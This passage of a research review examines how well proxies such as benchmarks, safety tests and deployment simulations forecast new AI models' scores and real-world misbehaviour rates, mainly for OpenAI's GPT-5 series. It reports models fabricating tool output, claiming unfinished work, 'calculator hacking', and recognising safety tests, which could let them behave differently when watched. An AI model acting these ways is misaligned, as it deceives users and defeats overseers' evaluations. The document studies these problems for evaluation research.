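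| Grok 3 Beta | 27 | 21 | 11.6% (9.2) | 7.2% (5.7) | 0.9% (0.5) |
| GPT-5 | 52 | 67 | 23.4% (14.0) | 9.0% (4.7) | 7.3% (4.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56 | 79 | 21.0% (9.1) | 13.3% (7.0) | 10.1% (5.7) |
| Median of all 27 | | | 15.6% (9.2) | 8.4% (4.8) | 5.0% (2.6) |

Part of this improvement is arithmetic, because the medians count each revealed score as an error of zero. In the extreme case, Grok 3 Beta, ten of the 21 scores are revealed, so the median is roughly the smallest of the 11 remaining errors. A typical model in the test has 34 public scores. If its errors follow a bell curve, the medians for the unrevealed scores alone would be about 9, 6 and 4.5 points instead of 9.2, 4.8 and 2.6. The first five scores still help a great deal, but the next five help less than they appear to in the published figures.

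The remaining gain depends on both the new measurements and the relation between benchmarks in older models. Without the older models, a developer could not use a coding score to predict a mathematics score. The random test, in which half of each model's scores were known, gives a rough idea of how much the relation contributes. Predicting the benchmark's average for every model gave a median error of about 10 points. Adjusting for each model's overall strength reduced it to about 8, and BenchPress reduced it to 4.6. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the detailed relations between benchmarks. But that test also used models from the same period as the target, so these relations could contribute a smaller share for a new generation.

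BenchPress predicted only slightly better when it had more older models to learn from. For the first nine of the 27 models, it had between 23 and 34 older models, and the median error with five of the new model's scores known was 5.0 points. For the last nine, it had between 48 and 59, and the median error was 4.7 points. The later models may have been harder to predict, which would hide some of the benefit. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also conclude that a small evaluation of the new model improves predictions more than additional older models do.

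The age of the older models does matter. In another test, the researchers divided all 84 models into thirds by release date and predicted the newest third from three known scores each. Fitting BenchPress on the middle third gave better predictions than fitting it on the oldest. This may have worsened the predictions for DeepSeek-R1, because OpenAI's o1 was the only established reasoning model among the 23 that came before it. But it cannot fully explain the large error for DeepSeek-R1 with one known score, because the predictions for GPT-5 were no better, even though the table contained many reasoning models by then.

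A developer can also choose which benchmarks to run. The five that best reconstructed the table were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, and they reduced the median error to 3.9 points. The researchers used the same models to choose these five and to measure the error, so the error may be larger for a later model.

Some errors were much larger than these medians. In the random test, intervals meant to contain 90% of the true scores were 27 points wide. A developer could not use such an interval to decide whether its model beats a close rival. The researchers set the width from errors on other scores in the same table, so if the errors were larger for a new generation of models, the true scores would fall outside the intervals more often than intended.

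Some predictions are much safer than others, and a developer can often tell which. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a small network to estimate the risk of each prediction. The network's inputs were how much several prediction methods disagreed, as the science and coding scores did in the invented table, and how much data supported the prediction. The median error was 1.8 points on the fifth of predictions rated safest. A developer could accept those predictions and run the benchmarks for the rest.

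### When all the new models score higher

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, tested a simpler method at several cut-off dates. He converts each score to z, its distance from the older models' average in units of their standard deviation. If a new model scores z on one benchmark, and that benchmark has a correlation of r with a second among the older models, the model's predicted score on the second is r·z. For example, if r is 0.8 between science and mathematics, a model 1.5 standard deviations above average in science is predicted to be 1.2 above average in mathematics. When several scores are known, he uses multiple regression.

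The benchmarks to run come from a rule called facility location. It chooses a set A that maximises

F(A) = Σⱼ max(rᵢⱼ), taking the maximum over the benchmarks i in A and counting negative correlations as zero

Each benchmark j thus contributes its correlation with its best proxy in the set. Smola measured success by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared prediction errors to the sum of z². It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as accurate as the older models' average.

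The table gives R² for predictions made from five chosen benchmarks. HELM Lite is a set of language tests from Stanford, and MTEB tests embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The last column shows the average result when Smola divided the same models at random into groups of the same sizes.

| Source of scores and cut-off | Older models | Newer models | R² on newer models | R² with random split |
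|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite, first release | 30 | 61 | 0.718 | 0.694 |
| MTEB, March 2026 | 263 | 57 | 0.734 | 0.784 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, January 2025 | 2,593 | 1,888 | 0.736 | 0.698 |
| Epoch AI, July 2024 | 83 | 194 | 0.882 | 0.365 |
| Epoch AI, January 2025 | 119 | 158 | 0.635 | 0.409 |
| Epoch AI, July 2025 | 164 | 113 | 0.462 | 0.417 |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | 194 | 83 | 0.441 | 0.408 |

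R² was about as high for newer models as for randomly chosen ones, and sometimes much higher, but this comparison is misleading. R² measures how much better the predictions are than simply guessing the older models' average. If all the new models are much better than the old ones, even a crude prediction that they will all do well gets a high R².

For example, suppose five new models have z scores of 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 on a benchmark, and the prediction is 3.0 for all of them. The squared errors add up to 0.1 and the squared z scores to 45.1, so R² is 0.998, yet the prediction doesn't distinguish between the five models. Smola's correction replaces the older models' average with the new models' average, so the sum in the denominator becomes 0.1 and the corrected R² is 0.

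On HELM Lite, the correction reduced R² from 0.718 to 0.371, which is 0.31 lower than the corrected R² for random splits. The gap was similar for every other way of choosing benchmarks. The new models were therefore harder to predict than the old ones, although the uncorrected figures did not show this. On MTEB, the corrected R² was 0.515. Missing data caused some of the difficulty there, since the new models had results for only 44% of the benchmarks, compared with 72% in the random splits.

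Accuracy fell furthest on Epoch AI's data, where new models score far above old ones. At the January 2025 cut-off, the corrected R² was −0.963, and no method of choosing benchmarks gave a figure above zero. The squared errors were almost twice as large as those from predicting the new group's average for every new model. This comparison is demanding because nobody knows that average before the new models appear. A method could also fail it by misjudging how far the whole group has advanced, even if it ranked the models roughly correctly. The comparison is still relevant to a developer who releases a model late in a generation and can already see its rivals' scores.

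The uncorrected figures for the Open LLM Leaderboard showed no such fall at any of three cut-off dates. One likely reason is that many of the later entries were new variants of old base models. All of these results use a single split per cut-off, and the corrected figures have no confidence intervals.

### How stable the relations between benchmarks are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found some evidence that the broad pattern of scores lasts. They removed the newest 17 models from the table as a group, then predicted the rest of each one's scores from the older models and two-thirds of its own scores. BenchPress's method, which uses two numbers for each model and benchmark, still worked better than versions that used one number or more than two. When they repeated the random test in August 2026 on a larger table of 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points, slightly lower than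 before.

The first of the two numbers mostly reflects general capability. The second separates benchmarks for coding and long documents from those for competition mathematics and web search. These broad differences could well persist through several generations even if the relation between two particular benchmarks changes.

Correlations between particular pairs of benchmarks are much less certain. Of 132 benchmarks with enough data, 127 had a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, with some other benchmark. But some of these correlations rest on very few models. The correlation of 0.99 between GDPval, which tests economically valuable work, and WideSearch, which tests web search, is based on only five. As with the small climate ensembles, a high correlation in so small a sample can easily arise by chance.

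Smola shows that correlations among the models used for fitting can badly overstate how well a few benchmarks predict the rest. In a sparse, earlier version of the BenchPress table, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, one of his methods chose five benchmarks to run. The correlations implied an R² of 0.756 on models held out at random, but the actual figure was −0.085. On MMLU, where he had results from 5,452 models and no missing scores, the expected R² was 0.921 and the actual R² was 0.920. In another sparse table, cutting the calibration set from about 106 models to about 12 reduced the R² for facility location from 0.614 to 0.137.

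Smola's predictions failed on an earlier version of the table that gave Zeng and Papailiopoulos a median error of 4.6 points. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos knew half of each model's scores, while Smola used at most five, and many models lacked some of those. They also reported a median, which ignores how large the worst misses are, whereas Smola's R² squares every miss and so depends heavily on the worst. A method can be close on most benchmarks and still be so wrong on a few that its average squared error is no lower than a guess would give.

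An evaluator also can't count on these methods to cover skills missing from the table. When Smola chose benchmarks without considering one group, such as a particular type of MTEB task, the chosen set predicted that group no better than a random set did. Results on a test of a newly noticed behaviour are even harder to predict, because there may be no scores from older models to show how the test relates to other benchmarks.

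## Safety tests and real use: the GPT-5 series

A developer can check a predicted benchmark score by running the rest of the benchmark, but has to wait until after release to check a predicted production rate, which is how often a behaviour occurs in real use. Williams and colleagues predicted production rates for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in March 2026, and published the forecasts with the outcomes in June. Only one of their three methods depends on a relation fitted to earlier models, and it was the least accurate in the categories where all three can be compared.

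### Three forecasts of the same rates

The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished work that is not done.

The calibrated forecast starts from a test called Challenging Prompts, whose results OpenAI publishes in the safety report, or system card, for each new model. The prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models answered badly, so models fail them far more often than they misbehave in ordinary use. GPT-5.1 produced harassment on 29% of the relevant prompts, but in only 70 of every 100,000 replies to real users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that the test's error rates do not represent average use. To convert them into production rates, Williams and colleagues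 fitted a separate line for each category:

log q = α · log x + β

Here x is the failure rate on the test and q is the production rate. The team fitted α and β on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put GPT-5.4's test result into the fitted equation. Each line is fitted to three points, too few for a useful prediction interval. The test covers only nine of the 20 categories, and all nine are types of disallowed content.

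The second forecast is the no-change baseline, which gives GPT-5.4 the same rates as its direct predecessor, GPT-5.2. The third, deployment simulation, has the new model answer conversations taken from its predecessor's use:

1. Draw conversations at random from GPT-5.2's use and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Have another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade the reply for each kind of misbehaviour.
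4. Use the share of bad replies as the forecast.

This procedure assumes that users will bring similar conversations to the new model, and that the model will behave in the simulation as it does in the product. It does not use any relation calibrated on earlier models, so its success is not evidence that calibrated proxies predict the behaviour of a new generation.

To measure the outcomes, the team ran the same graders on about 700,000 conversations that users had with GPT-5.4 between 12 and 26 March. They also graded about 200,000 conversations with each of the three earlier models, for a total of about 1.3 million. The sample covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes corporate accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

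### How the calibrated lines did

The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for the nine categories that have all three forecasts.

| Category | No-change forecast | Challenging Prompts line | Simulation | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
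| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Other sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

The median multiplicative error (the larger of the forecast and the outcome, divided by the smaller) was about 1.9 for the calibrated lines, 1.5 for simulation and 1.4 for the no-change forecast. The calibrated lines were further from the outcome than the no-change forecast in five of the nine categories. On this evidence, OpenAI would have made better forecasts by repeating the old rates than by using the test results.

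Such a line can fail when the test finds no unsafe answers, as happened with GPT-5.4 on non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers estimated the failure rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of failures and N is the number of prompts. The forecast then depended on how many prompts the test contained, and it was 16 times too low. The system card had reported a statistically significant improvement in this category, but in real use the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4.

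For extremism, every model in the series scored a perfect zero on the test, so the test could not distinguish between them, although their production rates ranged from 0.1 to 4.6. The adjusted scores could differ only because the number of prompts graded differed, but the procedure still fitted a line to them and produced a forecast.

Among the three earlier models, those that failed the sexual content test more often produced less sexual content in real use, so the fitted line slopes the wrong way. A refit from the published figures gives a slope of about −1. GPT-5.4 failed the test more often than GPT-5.2, so the line predicted a fall from 89 to 54, but the actual rate rose to 110. The line for violent wrongdoing also slopes downward. With only three models, these slopes could easily be chance, but they could also mean that behaviour in the hardest conversations poorly predicts behaviour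 in ordinary ones, where most of the misbehaviour occurs.

The proxy also changes over time. OpenAI introduced Challenging Prompts because models had become too good at its earlier tests, and Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's results because the graders had changed since its release. When OpenAI ran the test on the next model, GPT-5.5, the pass rate on hate fell from 94% to 87%. OpenAI traced the fall to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Fitting a line to the uncorrected score would have meant counting harmless translations as misbehaviour.

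### Direction

Simulation was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across the last three releases, 13 of the production rates in these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of these cases and Challenging Prompts in 7.

Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4. Simulation was right in all four and Challenging Prompts in two. The other nine cases concern GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, whose outcomes were already available when the team made its retrospective forecasts. Three of the six failures for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where the score stayed at zero and the researchers counted the lack of a prediction as an error. Excluding those three cases, Challenging Prompts was right in 7 of 10.

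These direction forecasts compare raw test scores and don't use the fitted lines. For sexual content, GPT-5.4's worse raw score correctly predicted a rise, but the line, fitted to only a few models, predicted a fall.

### Simulation against no change

The results did not support the team's main hypothesis that simulation would beat the no-change baseline over all 20 categories. Simulation was better in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

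The score was the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the forecast made the actual outcome. If p is the forecast rate and q the observed one, the average loss per reply is

−[q · ln p + (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)]

For rare behaviours, the part of this loss that a perfect forecast would have avoided is approximately

q · ln(q/p) − q + p

If p and q both double, this penalty doubles too, although the multiplicative error is the same. The penalty for forecasting half the true rate is therefore 100 times as large for a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies as for one that occurs three times.

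The comparison therefore depended on a few categories. Simulation did very well on lying about tools, forecasting a rate of 198 per 100,000 when the actual rate rose from 65 to 207. It did badly on fabricated facts, forecasting 127 when the rate rose from 268 to 322. These two results almost cancelled out, so most of the overall deficit came from a third category, calculator hacking.

The researchers tested for significance with a sign-flip test. If the two methods were equally good, each category's difference in score could as easily have gone the other way. They therefore tried every combination of signs and counted how often the average was at least as favourable to simulation as the observed average. This happened in 66% of combinations (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence that simulation did better.

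Simulation and the no-change baseline did almost equally well on multiplicative error, which treats rare and common behaviours alike. The geometric mean of the errors was 1.75 for simulation and 1.80 for the baseline. Simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Splitting the categories this way favours simulation, because the baseline is furthest off where the change is largest. Still, simulation predicted that lies about tools would triple, which the baseline could not.

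Williams and colleagues attribute part of the result to a fairly constant bias in their simulation, which matters most where the true rate hardly changes. A developer could try to correct for this bias before release. For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 and the real rate was 56.0. Raising GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 in the same proportion gives 54, much closer to the observed 63.4. Correcting all nine categories in the table this way would have reduced the median error from 1.5 to about 1.25, but worsened the forecasts for non-violent wrongdoing and sexual content. Nobody has yet tested this modest use of an earlier model's results on a model whose outcomes were unknown.

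### Changes to the registered forecasts

The team publicly registered its forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, then changed them twice. After GPT-5.4's release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main analysis therefore uses forecasts made before the team saw the outcomes, but too late for a developer to use them in deciding on the release.

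After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes that had favoured simulation. An error in their code had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse. They had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which weakened the no-change baseline.

| Version | Categories won against no change | p | Categories won against Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
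| Registered 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Registered 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after outcomes were known | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The last figure is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers caution against treating it as confirmatory because they settled the final calculation after seeing the outcomes. They had good reason to correct a plain error, and the correction made their own method's results worse. But if the corrected result had been less favourable to them, they might have looked for further errors. The March version, the only one from around the time of release, had no significant advantage over either alternative.

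OpenAI had used an early form of the simulation in the system card. It estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. It expected fewer in practice because other safety systems would catch some. The rate measured later was 63 per 100,000. OpenAI also took the results as a sign that "very significant increases" in misbehaviour were unlikely. Calculator hacking and lying about tools then each became about three times as common as with GPT-5.2, and extremist content, which had been very rare, became about five times as common.

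OpenAI assessed its own method in this study, using private data that nobody else can examine. The same graders produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so if they miss half of all lies about tools, both figures will be half what they should be and will still agree. Close agreement therefore shows that simulation can predict the graders' figures, which may differ from how often the model misbehaves. The results are more believable because OpenAI published a failed main hypothesis and two unfavourable corrections.

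### The worst miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4. Instead, it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find out where such errors came from, the team ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own use. Comparing the three rates splits the error into two factors:

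forecast / observed = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / observed)

The first factor on the right reflects changes in what users ask, because the model and the test environment are the same in both simulations. The second factor reflects differences between the test environment and the real product, because both rates come from GPT-5.4's own period of use. Either factor can be above or below 1, so the two errors sometimes partly cancel.

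The test environment caused most of the largest errors. The researchers calculate that with a perfect environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. They suspect the main problem was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem because a web search today returns different results from one made two months ago, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

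Williams and colleagues address this by having another language model imitate the tools. They tried it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used GPT-5.4 for coding, and gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Rates of misbehaviour in these simulations were also roughly the same as in the real sessions. They then used the method to forecast rates of misbehaviour for GPT-5.5, but have not reported how the forecasts compared with the rates in actual use.

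Changes in what users asked caused smaller errors, but they also show that a model does not have a fixed production rate. In the median category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation comes from changes OpenAI made to the product in the meantime. The researchers sampled conversations from GPT-5.2's first seven weeks and now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

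Unlike a calibrated line, simulation can reveal behaviour nobody has a test for. OpenAI's automated search through simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but this is a single case, found in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common. The method has too little data for rare behaviours, and *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages.

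### Tests that models recognise

A safety test is a poor proxy if the model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI says this has already affected the results of some safety evaluations. Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing a safety evaluation, and for any discussion of how someone might oversee or grade it.

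| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Mentions a safety evaluation | Thinks about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of capability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

Scheming means secretly working against the people in charge, and reward hacking means cheating to get a better score. The separate copy of GPT-5.2 recognised almost every traditional test as a test, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

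The first column shows only that a model can recognise the tests when asked, not that GPT-5.2 noticed it was being tested while it was answering. The second column is better evidence of that, but the 26.8% comes almost entirely from one large test about sabotaging safety research. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the model never mentioned an evaluation.

If models behave better when they recognise a test, a line fitted to predict production rates from test scores depends on how often the calibration models recognised the test. The line can fail when a new generation recognises the test more often. This probably isn't why the Challenging Prompts lines failed. Those prompts come from real conversations and were not among the tests in this experiment. The good result for simulation is also limited, because GPT-5.2 was answering conversations from its own period of use. In an actual forecast,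 a different model will have written the earlier replies, and the new model might notice.

### How long old prompts remain useful

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's recent conversations, so the team tried simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which volunteers agreed to share in exchange for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for simulations based on recent conversations. The WildChat simulations correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

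These results are respectable for conversations that old, but the no-change forecast for GPT-5.4 was more accurate than WildChat's average. WildChat is mainly useful to people who can't make a no-change forecast because they don't know the previous model's rates.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Because the rates spanned four orders of magnitude, this is accurate enough to tell a common behaviour from a very rare one, but not to enforce a limit on a particular behaviour. Within each category, the correlation between the models' WildChat and production rankings averaged 0.57.

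The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. They report errors about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight types of misalignment, since six of the eight are these same categories. The discrepancy may arise because the larger figure uses raw ratios, which become enormous when a behaviour is very rare in the WildChat replies. A separate statistical comparison also found the agentic categories significantly harder to predict, so the weakness is probably real, though its size is unclear.

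The likely reason is that WildChat contains little of the work that people now give to agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Old prompts can still reveal new behaviour, however. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to that in real use, although this behaviour did not exist when people wrote those messages.

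WildChat's conversations are older than current ChatGPT use, but they also came from volunteers on a different website, so the extra error doesn't isolate the effect of age. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, from October 2026, isolates it better by keeping the model fixed and changing only the date of the test items. Across 19 open models, the largest prediction errors grew most as the items aged. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the error more than doubled as the items' age rose from one month to twelve.

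Using only the latest year's items reduced the average error by about a third compared with pooling all earlier years. But there is no general correction for the age of items, because performance can drift either way. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did better on more recent news questions but worse on predicting citations in more recent scientific papers. These datasets measure accuracy, not misbehaviour, so *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* supports the WildChat results only indirectly.

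Fresh prompts are easy to use in a simulation, which needs only the new model's replies. But a line calibrated on earlier models needs results from all of them on the same prompts. Each time OpenAI replaced old prompts, it would have to rerun GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the new ones before fitting a line for the next release.

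## Why fitted relations break

Some of the relations in the cases above failed because they were chance correlations, or because all the models shared a simplification. Others were real when evaluators fitted them but stopped holding later, because developers changed how they trained models or because a test came to measure something different. Such a change often shows up in a plot of the target against the proxy, with one point per model. The new models may lie above or below the old line, follow a line with a different slope, scatter more widely, or pile up at one end of the proxy's scale.

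### A change in training methods

Image classifiers show that a very close relation can fail suddenly. For years, researchers trained models on about 1.2 million labelled photographs from a collection called ImageNet and tested the models on other photographs from the same collection. They also wanted to know how well the models would do on pictures from elsewhere, such as sketches or images of objects seen from odd angles.

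Accuracy on ImageNet was an excellent proxy for accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new set of test photographs collected in the same way as the original. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models and fitted a line to the 78 with ordinary ImageNet training. The r² rounded to 1.00. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, got 0.996 with 219 models. In similar tests on other image collections, they found that changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it.

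Taori and colleagues measured departures from the line with a quantity they called effective robustness:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new images, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy the line predicts. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions to the line had trained on far more data, and they were only one or two points above it. One model trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line. Taori and colleagues thought larger improvements would probably need new algorithms.

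OpenAI released CLIP in early 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how it learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the possible categories, so it can take the ImageNet test without training on ImageNet's labels. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lost about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP lost only 6. Across five sets of shifted images, the paper lists gains over standard models ranging from 6 points, on ImageNetV2, to 74 points.

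Miller and colleagues had already worked out a simplified theory that allows for such a departure. Suppose that each image is a point in a space with many dimensions, and that the two categories form round clouds centred on μ and −μ with spread σ. For the shifted images, multiply the centres by α, move them a distance β in some random direction, and multiply the spread by γ. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary, a little algebra gives

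Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (β/γσ) · m

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m measures how closely the direction the classifier relies on matches the direction of the move. If the training data contain no information about the move, the two directions are unrelated. Unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles, so m is close to zero and every classifier falls near the same line. A model whose training data did contain such information can have a positive m and lie above the line. With α/γ at 0.7, for example, a classifier that gets 90% of ordinary images right should get 82% of the shifted ones. If the last term adds 0.3, it gets 88%.

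CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so Fang and colleagues tested the possible causes separately. They recovered the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained a CLIP model on them. It fell on roughly the same line as ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures, so learning from text was not the cause. Next they took about 15 million captioned pictures from the photo site Flickr, which do make CLIP models more robust. A model that learned from the pictures alone, and then from category names found in a small share of the captions, scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a full CLIP model. Neither the wording of the category names nor CLIP's training objective explained the gain. The remaining explanation was the greater variety of the training images. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports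 this, as it also classes CLIP models trained only on ImageNet's captioned pictures as not robust.

An evaluator could not have corrected for the new data with a single adjustment. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared six sources of training images and found that their effects varied substantially from one kind of shift to another. According to *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP generally gave no improvement outside natural shifts. CLIP also got only 88% of handwritten digits right, worse than a very simple classifier that works directly from the pixels. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data.

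Before CLIP, a forecaster could have fitted a regression to about 200 models and calculated a very narrow prediction interval, because the fit was nearly perfect. But almost all of those models had learned from the same photographs, so the data contained little information about what would happen when developers trained models on different ones.

### Safety tests that track capability

Changes in safety training can break a relation in a similar way. Many safety tests are vulnerable to this because their scores mostly reflect general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave 24 base models and 22 chat models a capability score, the first principal component of their results on 14 ordinary benchmarks. They then measured its rank correlation with safety benchmark scores, with signs set so that a positive correlation means more capable models appear safer. Among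 chat models, the correlation was 0.80 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and 0.83 for one version of TruthfulQA. "Safetywashing" means presenting such gains in capability as progress on safety.

Suppose a developer uses a test of this kind to predict how often its chatbots will help with crimes. Let C be a chatbot's capability and T the amount of safety training it has had, and suppose that

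ln(rate of misbehaviour) = k − pC − qT

where k, p and q are positive constants. The test measures only C. If the developer gave each earlier chatbot more safety training in proportion to its capability, so that T = cC, the fitted line has a slope of −(p + qc) and may fit extremely well. Now suppose that users complain about needless refusals, and the developer reduces the safety training of the next chatbot. The test score rises as usual and the line predicts less misbehaviour, but the forecast of the logarithm is too low by q(cC − T). Even if capability had no effect of its own (p = 0), the earlier chatbots would have shown a strong correlation.

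Comparing base models with chat models gives some idea of how much training can change a test's correlation with capability. On CyberSecEval 2 MITRE, which tests whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks, the correlation was −0.25 for base models and 0.55 for chat models. On one set of harmful requests, it rose from −0.42 to 0.24. On a test of whether models write insecure code when given instructions, it instead fell from −0.43 to −0.90. Each group had only about two dozen models, so the −0.25 could easily be chance. Base and chat models are also not successive generations, but a line fitted to one group would still predict the other poorly.

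Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers concentrate on safety benchmarks that have a low correlation with capability. This is a sensible way to choose problems that making models larger won't solve, but it doesn't guarantee a better proxy. They acknowledge that a test can also have a low correlation because it is too noisy to measure anything.

### Training towards the proxy

Developers usually know which benchmarks others will use to judge their models, and they can train accordingly without seeing the test questions. Some add question-answering practice to a base model's training text. Others try several mixtures of training text and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

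To measure its effect, they tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, the general knowledge and school mathematics benchmarks. They fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is training compute, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones at the same compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

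The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks before testing it. The MMLU practice set had about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and the mathematics set had about 600,000 examples. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little. The remaining difference between them was small and not statistically significant. As a check, the researchers gave the extra training to only some copies of the older models, which produced a gap like the original one. The gap disappeared again when both groups of copies were trained further.

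The newer models seem to have improved on MMLU by becoming better at multiple-choice tests, without knowing much more. In the usual format, a model sees four lettered answers and picks a letter. Their advantage almost disappeared when the test instead measured which answer the model considered the most likely continuation of the question. An evaluator who predicted knowledge from ordinary MMLU scores, using a line fitted to the older models, would have overestimated how much the newer ones knew.

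In a plot of target against proxy, training for the proxy moves new models to the right, so they lie below an upward-sloping line. Training for the target, as in the comparison with compute, moves them up, so they lie above it. Unequal training also changes how the models rank. After the correction, the average model moved 7.7 places out of 56 on GSM8K, and one moved 21 places.

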